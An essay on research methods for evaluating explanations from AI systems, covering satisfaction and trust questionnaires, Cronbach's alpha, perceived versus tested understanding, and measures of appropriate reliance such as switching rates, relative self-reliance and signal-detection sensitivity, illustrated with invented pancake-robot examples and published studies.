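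The 2023 list also lacks one of the original nine statements, about whether the explanation lets people judge when to trust the system and when not to. That statement was the closest to appropriate trust, but people's answers to it would show only whether they felt able to judge.

Asking whether the amount of detail was "too little", "about right" or "too much" would add the missing penalty for excess. Someone who finds the three-part answer tedious may truthfully agree that it has sufficient detail, but this question lets them say that it has too much. It is better to report the share of people who gave each answer than to average the answers, because equal numbers of "too little" and "too much" would average out to "about right". A chi-squared test can then check whether the shares differ between groups by more than chance would explain.

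*Measures for explainable AI* also includes a checklist with similar content, but it is for researchers who did not build the system. They answer yes or no to questions about whether an explanation is good, before any users see it. Data on the checklist's reliability are still needed, according to XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page from an explainable AI toolkit. A good result on the checklist can't replace ratings from users, who may have different goals and know less about the system.

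### Cronbach's alpha

Papers that use questionnaires usually report *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how consistently people answer the statements that make up a scale. For a scale with *k* statements:

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total scores)

Variance measures how much answers differ between people. If the answers to different statements are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is zero. If the same people give high answers to every statement, the variance of the totals is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches one. Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable.

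Suppose four people rate an explanation on three statements:

| | Satisfying | Enough detail | Complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Carla | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| David | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The three separate variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or about 0.93. People who gave a high answer to one statement mostly gave high answers to the others.

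But alpha doesn't show what the statements measure. Three questions about how friendly the robot seems could produce an alpha of 0.93 even if the researcher called them a measure of understanding. A scale has *validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Showing this requires other evidence, such as higher scores for explanations known to be better.

Alpha also rises when a scale gets longer. If all *k* statements in a scale have equal variance and their average correlation is *r*, alpha is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With an average correlation of 0.4, four statements give an alpha of 0.73 and twenty give 0.93, even though the twenty are no more strongly correlated than the four.

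A scale can have a high alpha even when it measures two things. For example, a scale might have three statements about clarity and three about completeness, with correlations of 0.8 between statements on the same topic and only 0.3 between statements on different topics. The average correlation is 0.5, which gives an alpha of 0.86. If contrastive explanations are clearer and full ones more complete, the two advantages could cancel out in the total score, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that people saw no difference.

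Before people ranked the explanations, Winikoff and Sidorenko asked them to rate how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each one was. People found E3, which gave only the valuing, more believable than E1, the longest explanation, but they found E1 more acceptable as an account of what the software had done. The researchers found this disagreement because they kept the three ratings separate instead of averaging them.

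The formula can also be used to check published figures. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation of 0.71 for their satisfaction scale. With eight statements, a correlation of 0.71 should give an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 implies a correlation of about 0.43. Very unequal variances might explain part of the gap, but one of the figures may be wrong. Alpha also depends on who answers and what they are rating. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.746 for an eight-statement version of the same scale.

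### Newer scales

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the satisfaction scale as widely used but never psychometrically validated. Hoffman and colleagues had concluded from their own tests that it was valid. Baer and colleagues' caution seems justified, because only eight people took part in the test of good and bad explanations.

Some newer scales ask about the system instead of the explanation. Schrills et al. (2024) argue for measuring whether users feel they can follow how a system processes information. The SIPA scale measures this with two statements each on transparency, understandability and predictability. After their experiment with the virtual assistant, Silva and colleagues proposed a questionnaire with parts on transparency, usability and how well people can predict the system. The three parts had alphas between 0.81 and 0.83, but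 the researchers identified them by analysing answers they already had, and left tests of the questionnaire's reliability and validity across studies to future work.

Schuff and colleagues did much more testing for their scale of *perceived predictability*, or how well people feel they can predict a system. They started with 60 statements and cut them to 40 based on the judgements of six experts. They then asked 20 online workers to rephrase each statement and explain their answers. This exposed problems with the statements and also with the answer scale, on which some people who said they were neutral chose 5 out of 7. The researchers therefore labelled all seven points in words. After further cuts, they tested 12 statements on 200 people and kept six.

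In that test, people saw one of five versions of an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how randomly the system behaved. If the scale works, people should give higher scores to the more predictable versions. The scores differed clearly overall, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the ten pairs of versions. The other four pairs differed less in how predictable they were. The test was a larger and more demanding version of Hoffman and colleagues' comparison with eight people.

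The six statements had an average correlation of 0.804, which gives the reported alpha of 0.961. An alpha that high may mean some statements are redundant. For example, people rate whether the system "behaves in a predictable manner" and whether there is "a consistent pattern" in its behaviour, which are almost the same question. Scores on the new scale correlated at 0.856 with scores on SIPA, so the two scales overlap a great deal. For a study of full and contrastive explanations, the new scale is a good measure of perceived understanding but can't replace questions about the explanation itself.

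### Why choices and ratings can disagree

People who see two explanations side by side may choose the one that gets lower ratings when separate groups each see only one. Christopher Hsee showed this kind of reversal in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered about $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. When separate groups saw one dictionary each, they offered about $20 for the larger one and $24 for the smaller one.

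Hsee's explanation was that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Someone who sees both dictionaries can tell that one has twice as many entries.

The completeness of an explanation, like the number of entries, is hard to judge without a comparison. A person who reads only "I did this because I do not have a mixer" doesn't know that the full explanation also mentions two goals, so they may rate the short answer as complete. When they see both, they may prefer the full one, or they may decide that the goals were obvious and like the short answer even more. An awkward sentence is more like the torn cover, because people will notice it whether they see one explanation or both.

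Michael Birnbaum showed in 1999 that ratings from separate groups can put two things in the wrong order. He asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is on a ten-point scale, and another group to rate 221. The average rating was about 5.1 for 9 and 3.1 for 221. Presumably 9 made people think of other small numbers, among which it is large, while 221 made them think of numbers in the hundreds. Each group's answers were reasonable, but the groups used different standards, so comparing their averages makes no sense.

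If each person sees only one explanation, readers of a one-sentence explanation might compare it with other short messages, while readers of a longer one might compare it with a proper report. The short explanation could then get the higher rating even if everyone would prefer the longer one after seeing both. Random allocation doesn't prevent this, because the explanation itself changes the standard people use to rate it. A researcher could set a common standard by first showing every group the same example explanation, but that makes the experiment less like ordinary use.

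Neither method is always better. People using a robot normally see one explanation at a time, so side-by-side choices can exaggerate differences that users would never notice. But a designer choosing between versions may still want to know which one people prefer when they can see the alternatives.

The lack of a comparison may also explain why people accept explanations that contain almost no information. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments. One group got useful explanations, for example that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third got none. Everyone then took a test without explanations.

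| | Useful explanation | Empty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the test, in years | 2.52 | 3.05 | 2.87 |

People who had read useful explanations did significantly better than people who had read empty ones (p = .0025). According to the abstract, they also beat the group without explanations, but that difference was significant only for the accuracy-based bonus payments (p = .036), not for the errors themselves (p = .073). Yet the two groups that saw explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. A further test indicated that any difference in satisfaction was smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale.

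The satisfaction result is weaker evidence about explanations than it seems, because two of the three statements were about whether people enjoyed the agent or working with it. The researchers also asked whether the explanations had helped, but the evidence was too weak to show either that the groups differed or that they matched. Still, no one in the empty-explanation group had seen a useful explanation, so they had little reason to feel that anything was missing.

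### Perceived understanding against tested understanding

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested understanding with two kinds of prediction. In *forward simulation*, people predict the system's answer in a new case. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see the system's answer in one case and predict its answer to a changed version of that case. Asking what the robot would do if it had a mixer is a counterfactual question.

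The researchers tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The systems judged whether film reviews were positive or whether people earned more than $50,000. Students predicted the systems' answers, saw explanations and then made the same predictions again, so the researchers could measure how much the explanations helped. In the forward test, the students never saw explanations for the cases they had to predict, since an explanation can give the answer away. The systems were also wrong in half of those cases, so students couldn't do well by working out the correct answer and assuming the system would agree.

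Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved accuracy. One raised it by about 11 points for the income system, and the other by about 10 points on counterfactual questions. A combination of four methods was among the most highly rated explanations but did not clearly improve accuracy.

Students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 for whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more likely to predict correctly after seeing explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For incomes, the range was −2.6 to +5.3.

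These ranges include zero, but they also include relationships strong enough to be useful. A gain of five points for each step on the scale would mean a large difference between the lowest and highest ratings. Hase and Bansal say they have not shown that there is no association. Their study is a reason not to use ratings in place of a test, but it doesn't prove that ratings are uninformative.

Baer and colleagues' results suggest that ratings might be informative only when explanations are fully correct. They had 200 people predict whether a simulated AI would label a wavy line A or B. The label depended on a peak or a dip hidden in the line, and the explanation was a highlighted area meant to show where it was. The highlighting overlapped with the right place by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted 69% of the labels correctly with fully correct highlighting, but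 only 54% and 53% at the two lowest levels, where guessing would give 50%. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct.

This makes sense if people judge an explanation by whether it seems clear to them. People who find a correct explanation clear have probably understood the system, but those who find a partly wrong one clear may have a false idea of how the system works. Explanations that a goal-driven robot takes directly from its own program should be closer to fully correct, so ratings may be more useful for them. But a correlation among people who saw the same explanation doesn't show which of two explanations would teach people more.

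In an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, another 200 people saw 20 decisions by a program that judged the mood of restaurant reviews, then predicted its decisions on new sentences. People who felt better able to predict the program tended to predict it better, while those who trusted it more tended to predict it worse. So asking people about a specific ability may be a better guide to that ability than asking about trust in general.

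But explanations changed how predictable the program seemed without changing how well people predicted it. Making the program more random worsened people's predictions, but the program seemed no less predictable to them. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of explanations on accuracy.

Prediction tests also have weaknesses. By the time of the test, some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand (2021)* describes a later experiment that reduced this problem by mixing the learning and testing phases. People can also predict a system well without knowing why it acts as it does. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked how the AI decided. *Measures for explainable AI* therefore recommends asking people to explain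 their predictions and say how confident they are, and using more than one test of understanding.

The choice of questions matters especially when comparing full and contrastive explanations. The question "What will the robot do when it has a mixer?" concerns the one reason that both explanations give, while "What will it do if nobody wants pancakes?" concerns a goal that only the full explanation mentions. A test with only mixer questions would hide any benefit of the extra reasons, and one with only goal questions would give readers of the full explanation an advantage. Researchers should decide which predictions users will need to make, and write the questions before the explanations.

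The timing of self-ratings matters too. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, described by Shymanski and colleagues, people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test than before it. The later rating also reflects how hard people found the questions, so a researcher who wants to know how far an explanation makes people overrate their understanding should ask for the rating after the explanation but before the test.

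## Measuring whether trust is appropriate

A study of appropriate trust has to include cases in which the system is wrong, as the hand-mixing scenario illustrated, or compare systems that differ in reliability.

Suppose a robot advises people on whether pancake batter is ready to cook, and an explanation raises the share of correct advice they follow from 70% to 80%. This is an improvement if the explanation helped them recognise correct advice. But if it also raised the share of incorrect advice they follow, say from 50% to 60%, it mostly made them more compliant. A researcher who tested only correct advice could not tell these two cases apart.

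In the simplest design, everyone gets a mixture of right and wrong advice. In another, some people work with a robot that is right nine times out of ten, and others with one that is right six times out of ten. People should trust the better robot more, and an explanation that widens this gap improves what Lee and See call resolution. An explanation that raises trust in both robots equally may reduce a general suspicion of robots, but it doesn't help people tell which robots are more reliable.

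Researchers who vary a robot's reliability also need to ask people a question whose answers they can compare with the truth, such as how many of the next ten batches the robot will judge correctly. If people expect eight and the robot is right 60% of the time, they trust it too much. Researchers can't check a rating on a five-point trust scale this way, because nobody knows which rating would be appropriate for a robot that is right 60% of the time.

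Participants also need a way to catch the errors, such as a photograph of the batter. Without one, they can only decide how often to believe the robot.

### Trust questionnaires

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most common one in 2000 for research on automation. Seven of its twelve statements express trust and five express distrust. According to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), the statements cover topics ranging from deceit to reliability and integrity. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because they found that people who agreed with one kind of statement tended to disagree with the other. Many researchers therefore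 reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all twelve.

Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them. They then examined which answers rose and fell together. A single score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably.

The choice matters because an average can hide very different opinions. On a seven-point scale, someone who answers 6 to every trust and distrust statement averages 4.3, and someone who answers 2 to all of them averages 3.7. Both look roughly neutral, although the first person reports high trust and high distrust and the second reports little of either. An explanation of a bad decision might also raise distrust without changing trust, and Scharowski and colleagues argue that distrust is the right response to an untrustworthy system. They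 cite a review in which only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measured distrust.

I would still be careful about concluding that trust and distrust are two separate attitudes. The distrust statements come first and are all negatively worded, while the trust statements are all positively worded. People who answer carelessly, or who don't like agreeing with criticism, could produce the same pattern. But reporting both scores takes no extra work.

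Another problem is that researchers change the wording of questionnaires, often replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few check whether the new version still measures the same thing. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they use.

Hoffman and colleagues, who developed the satisfaction scale, also made a trust scale for explainable AI, adapted from Jian's questionnaire and others. In their review of older scales, they describe one that asks only "Do you trust it?" and "Are you prepared to rely on it?" Asking these separately is useful, but the second answer is still what people say they would do. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* adds that Hoffman's scale can measure the effect of an explanation only in an experiment that compares people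 who got the explanation with people who didn't.

### How closely stated trust matches behaviour

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured both trust and behaviour in a fact-checking task. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, the system's degree of certainty and two documents that people could open to check the verdict. The verdict was right for four claims and wrong for four. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of why the system was certain or uncertain, and a third got no real explanation. For each claim, people chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

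People who reported more trust used the AI's verdict more often (*r* = .425). But differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in use (*r*² = .18), so two people with the same trust score could behave very differently.

There is also reason to doubt the figure. Warren and colleagues report *negative* correlations between trust and following the AI within each of the three groups, from −.17 to −.35. These could combine into a positive correlation only if the groups with more trust also followed the AI much more often. But the groups did not differ significantly in either trust or following, so one set of figures is probably wrong. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the same experiment as a chapter, so it is not a second result.

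Even a perfect correlation would not show that trust was appropriate, because it would reflect how often people followed the AI, not whether they did so at the right times. In this experiment, people who trusted the AI more also said they used the documents less (*r* = −.29), and those documents could have shown them that a verdict was wrong.

### An example with 200 decisions

Researchers measure behaviour in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose people judge from photographs whether batter is ready, see the robot's advice, and then give a final answer. One group makes 100 decisions without explanations of the advice, and another makes 100 with explanations. In each group, the robot is right 70 times and wrong 30 times, and people's first answers are right 60% of the time.

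| First answer | Robot's advice | Decisions in each group | Final answer follows the advice, no explanation | Final answer follows the advice, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Wrong | Right | 28 | 7 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **64** | **74** |

Because there are only two possible answers, a person who is wrong at first already agrees with wrong advice. The example assumes that nobody abandons an answer the robot agrees with. In a real study of this size, chance could easily produce differences this small, so the percentages are best read as if they came from a much larger study.

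Adding the rows gives the figures from the beginning of this section. People follow 49 of the 70 correct recommendations without an explanation (70%) and 56 with one (80%). They follow 15 of the 30 incorrect ones without an explanation (50%) and 18 with one (60%). The explanation raises agreement by ten percentage points for both correct and incorrect recommendations.

### Agreement, switching and accuracy

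The *agreement rate* is the share of all decisions in which the final answer matches the robot's advice. It rises from 64% without an explanation to 74% with one. The *switching rate* is the share of decisions in which the person changes to the robot's answer, counting only those in which their first answer differed from it. Each group has 46 such decisions. People switch in 10 of them (22%) without an explanation and in 20 (43%) with one.

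The switching rate shows the robot's influence more clearly than the agreement rate, which includes cases where people would have given the same answer anyway. But neither rate accounts for whether the advice was right, so the doubled switching rate could be good or bad.

When people estimate a number, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. If Anna guesses that the batter needs 10 minutes, the robot recommends 20, and she settles on 12, the weight is 2/10, or 0.2. This measure also doesn't show whether 20 minutes was good advice.

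Accuracy does take into account whether the recommendations are correct. Without an explanation, people follow 49 correct recommendations and reject 15 incorrect ones, so 64% of their final answers are right. With an explanation, they follow 56 and reject 12, which raises accuracy to 68%.

But as in the food experiment, the total depends on how often the system is right. If *p* is the share of advice that is correct, *H* the share of correct advice that people follow, and *F* the share of incorrect advice that they follow, then:

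accuracy = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)

If *H* and *F* both rise by ten points, accuracy changes by 10 × (2*p* − 1) points. That is a gain of four points for a robot that is right 70% of the time, no change for one that is right half the time, and a loss of four points for one that is right 30% of the time.

In the 2025 article *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer and colleagues criticize researchers for often confusing reliance with the quality of decisions. In the example, decision quality improves by four points, but anyone who accepted all the AI's advice would get 70%, better than either group.

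### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring two abilities separately: accepting help when one is wrong, and holding firm when one is right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the two definitions as formulas, which in words are:

- **Relative AI reliance** = wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice, divided by all wrong first answers followed by right advice.
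- **Relative self-reliance** = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice, divided by all right first answers followed by wrong advice.

In the example, people first answer wrongly and then get correct advice in 28 cases. They correct their answer in 7 of these cases without an explanation and in 14 with one, so relative AI reliance rises from 25% to 50%. In another 18 cases, people first answer correctly and then get wrong advice. They keep their answer in 15 of these cases without an explanation and in 12 with one, so relative self-reliance falls from 83% to 67%.

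The two ratios show that the explanation made people better at accepting good advice but worse at resisting bad advice, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Reporting only relative AI reliance would make the explanation look like a large success.

This also happens in real experiments. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based only on features of the case. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The size of that drop is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.0% to 24.6%.

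Subtracting the loss in relative self-reliance from the gain in relative AI reliance is misleading because the two ratios have different denominators. In the invented example, agreement rises by ten points for both right and wrong advice. People disagreed with 40% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so the same rise increases relative AI reliance by 25 points but reduces relative self-reliance by only 17. The difference looks like an improvement in judgement, but it comes from the denominators. Researchers should therefore publish the counts as well as the ratios.

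The ratios also leave out the 12 decisions in which both the person and the robot were wrong. Nobody in either group caught these errors, and an explanation that helped people catch them would not improve either ratio.

Finally, the ratios require people to give a first answer before they see the advice, and this may change what they do. Green and Chen's experiment suggested that people can make better decisions when they have to commit to an answer first. A study that asks for a first answer may therefore underestimate how much people over-rely on a robot that gives its advice straight away.

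### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory can measure how well people tell good advice from bad separately from their general willingness to follow advice. It doesn't require them to give an answer before seeing the advice. Researchers have long used it to study tasks such as spotting a faint signal among noise.

The idea is that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to the person who gets it. Correct advice seems more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some bad advice seems better than some good advice. People follow whatever seems convincing enough to pass a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is how far apart correct and incorrect advice seem on average. *Bias*, written *c*, is where people put the threshold. The formulas are:

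*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* and *F* are again the shares of correct and incorrect advice that people follow. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For the shares in the example, *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(60%) = 0.25, *z*(70%) = 0.52 and *z*(80%) = 0.84.

| | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity, *d′* | Bias, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
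| Explanation | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

A sensitivity of zero means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. A negative bias means they tend to follow advice, and a positive bias means they tend to reject it. In the example, the explanation hardly changes sensitivity but changes bias a good deal, so it has mainly made people more willing to agree.

Sensitivity rises slightly even though agreement rose by ten points for both kinds of advice, because the step from 70% to 80% is larger in standard deviations than the step from 50% to 60%. Researchers should decide before the study whether "no improvement" means an equal change in percentage points or an unchanged *d′*, since a small effect could pass one test and fail the other.

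The method is hard to use when each person sees only a few errors, because someone may follow none or all of the wrong advice. Their *F* is then 0% or 100%, and *z* is infinite at both values. It's usually better to fit one statistical model to everyone's decisions than to calculate *d′* for each person.

The published percentages from the fact-checking experiment are enough for a rough calculation:

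| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Sensitivity, *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

All three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of the explanations on how people used the verdicts. Most participants in each group opened the documents, and being able to check the claims may have mattered more than the explanations did. Unlike in the pancake example, someone who chooses to do more research on a correct verdict is being cautious rather than wrong.

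### Used cars: better results without better judgement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the invented example in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and an AI system's advice, which was right for 12 listings and wrong for 4. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

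Some people also saw a short explanation arguing for the AI's advice. Separately, some saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. This made four groups of 60 people:

| | Correct decisions, no explanation | Correct decisions, explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% | 63.9% | 2.1 points |
| Overall advice and the two separate conclusions | 63.1% | 66.9% | 3.8 points |

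Mishra and colleagues call these percentages "appropriate reliance", because with two possible answers a person can be right only by following correct advice or rejecting incorrect advice. The average gain from explanations was statistically significant in their planned one-sided test (*p* = .025), but in a two-sided test the *p*-value would be at the conventional limit of .05. Only the larger of the two separate gains was significant.

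The explanations didn't measurably improve people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. People followed 74.6% of correct advice with explanations and 69.9% without. They also followed slightly more incorrect advice with explanations, 62.3% compared with 60.0%. These rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.35 with explanations and 0.27 without, but the effects of explanations on following correct and incorrect advice didn't differ significantly.

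But this does not prove that explanations had no effect on judgement. Each person saw only four wrong recommendations, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight loss of discernment to a useful gain. The researchers also didn't record participants' first answers, so nobody can calculate Schemmer's two ratios from their data.

The separate conclusions had a clearer effect. When the AI reached the same conclusion from the photographs as from the technical details, showing people this made them follow more of both its correct advice (80.0% compared with 70.8%) and its incorrect advice (75.0% compared with 62.5%). People took the match as evidence that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not its two conclusions matched.

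Their results improved anyway because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so people make more correct decisions overall if they lose less than three points in rejecting bad advice for each point they gain in following good advice. Compared with the group with the least information, the group with the most lost less than one point for each point gained. Even so, the best group got 66.9% of decisions right, less than the 75% they would have got by accepting all the AI's advice.

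### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Always accepting the advice is not the best that anyone could do, because people sometimes know things the AI doesn't. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. The comparison involves four levels of performance:

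1. The *rational baseline* is the result of always following whichever is better on average, the AI or the person's own judgement.
2. The *rational benchmark* is the result the ideal decision-maker would get by choosing case by case.
3. The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the result the ideal decision-maker would get if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, but could choose the cases.
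4. The last is what the participants actually achieved.

Suppose an ideal decision-maker would get 82% of cases right, or 80% if it had to follow the AI as often as the participants do. The participants get 68%. They lose two percentage points by following the AI too often or too rarely, and twelve by following it in the wrong cases. An explanation that made them more cautious across the board could recover at most two points. To recover the other twelve, it would have to help them recognize when to follow the AI.

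Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Only a small part of the remaining loss came from following the AI too often or too rarely.

This comparison is the most informative but also the most demanding. Researchers have to estimate how often each combination of human judgement and AI advice is right, and decide what information the ideal decision-maker has. If participants can see details in a photograph that the researchers leave out of the calculation, the calculated ideal will be too low and people will seem closer to the ideal than they are.

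### Why two studies of over-reliance may not be comparable

Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean following the AI too often overall, rather than following wrong advice. Such differences in definition are common. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and found three ways of defining it. Ten experiments used what they call the *traditional view*, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Ten used Schemmer's *appropriateness view*, which also takes the first answer into account. Two used the *dominance view*, which is based on whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

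The three views can give the same event different names:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
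| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The top row is the oddest because a person who corrects a mistake thanks to good advice has relied appropriately under one view but *over*-relied, though beneficially, under another.

There is a real disagreement about the bottom row, where someone who was already wrong gets wrong advice. They would have made the same mistake without the robot, so there is a case for not blaming the advice. But the robot's agreement may have stopped them from checking, and the pancakes turn out just as badly. The traditional view suits researchers who care about results, and the appropriateness view suits those who want to isolate the advice's influence.

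The choice changes the numbers a lot. In the 200-decision example, people without an explanation followed 15 of 30 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance of 50%. If we count only the cases in which the person was right at first, they gave up the right answer in 3 of 18, or 17%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides the same 3 cases by all 46 initial disagreements, including those in which the robot was right, which gives 7%. A reader who saw 50% in one article and 7% in another would naturally think people had behaved very differently.

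For most studies of explanations, it is best to publish a table like the one for the 200 decisions, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. If the researchers have no first answers, they can still report how often people in each group followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

Raees and Papangelis want the field to agree on standard measures, which would help. But they point out that most of these measures assume a task with a fixed right answer, and that 20 of the 22 experiments used people without special expertise. Agreeing on standard measures would not make it safe to apply results about pancake batter to medical diagnosis.

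### Surveys without a decision task

A survey without a decision task, such as Winikoff's, can measure trust but not reliance. It can show whether that trust is appropriate if the system acts rightly in some scenarios and wrongly in others, and people rate their trust after each one.

For example, the robot might mix by hand in one scenario because it has no mixer, and in another because it wrongly believes that the mixer is broken. People should trust it less in the second. The following averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, are invented:

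| | Trust after right actions | Trust after wrong actions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Full explanation | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Contrastive explanation | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The full explanation produces the most trust, but it raises trust as much when the robot is wrong as when it is right. The contrastive explanation raises trust in right actions only slightly but lowers trust in wrong ones, so it gives people a better idea of when to trust the robot. A survey that showed only right actions would have favoured the full explanation.

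The difference between average trust ratings of right and wrong actions can mislead when ratings are close to the top of the scale. If right actions already average 4.8, an explanation can hardly raise their rating, but it can still raise the rating of wrong actions. Researchers can also calculate the AUC from these ratings, as Steyvers and colleagues did from confidence in right and wrong answers. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right action is rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It depends only on the order of the ratings, so it does not change when an explanation raises them all equally, unless some reach the top of the scale.

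After a robot makes a single bad decision, a participant who agrees with "I trust the system" could mean the robot in general or what it has just done. "I would let the robot handle a situation like this without checking" is clearer. Researchers should also ask whether the robot did the right thing, since some people will trust it after a wrong action because they missed the error, and others because they noticed the error and forgave it.

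The researchers must also be able to defend their view of which actions are wrong. An action that defeats the robot's stated goal is fairly safe to count as wrong. If the scenario depends on taste or ethics, people who distrust the "right" action may just disagree with the researchers. Writing scenarios in pairs that differ in one fact helps ensure that the wrong actions aren't also the longer or stranger ones.

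These ratings only show how much people say they trust the robot, and the fact-checking experiment gives little reason to assume that their behaviour will match. Researchers who have room for one more question can ask people after each scenario whether they would let the robot continue or take over themselves. The choice is hypothetical, but it lets researchers calculate the share of right actions and the share of wrong actions that people accept. The formulas for sensitivity and bias need only these two shares.

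## Writing the full, contrastive and no-explanation conditions

Comparing full and contrastive explanations shows the effect of contrast only if the two texts are otherwise alike. A researcher who writes both by hand may make one clearer or friendlier, and readers may respond to that. Winikoff reduced this risk by having software pick the reasons for both explanations from the same model of the agent's decisions. The contrastive version adds a filter to the procedure used for the full one.

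### One tree, two answers

The model describes a software agent with *beliefs* (its stored information about the world), *desires* (its goals) and *intentions* (the plans it is carrying out). A *goal-plan tree* shows how these fit together, with the main goal at the top, the ways of reaching it below, and the actions at the bottom. At some points in the tree the agent has to do everything listed below, and at others it chooses one option.

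The standard example comes from Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?* An agent wants coffee and can get it in three places:

- **Kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available. The agent gets a staff card (either its own or a colleague's), goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee.
- **Office coffee**, if Ann is in her office. The agent goes there, gets a coffee pod and makes the coffee.
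- **Shop coffee**, if it has money. The agent goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee.

In Winikoff's version, Ann is out, but the agent has money and could use either card. It gets its own card and then coffee from the kitchen. Somebody asks the agent, "Why did you get your own staff card?"

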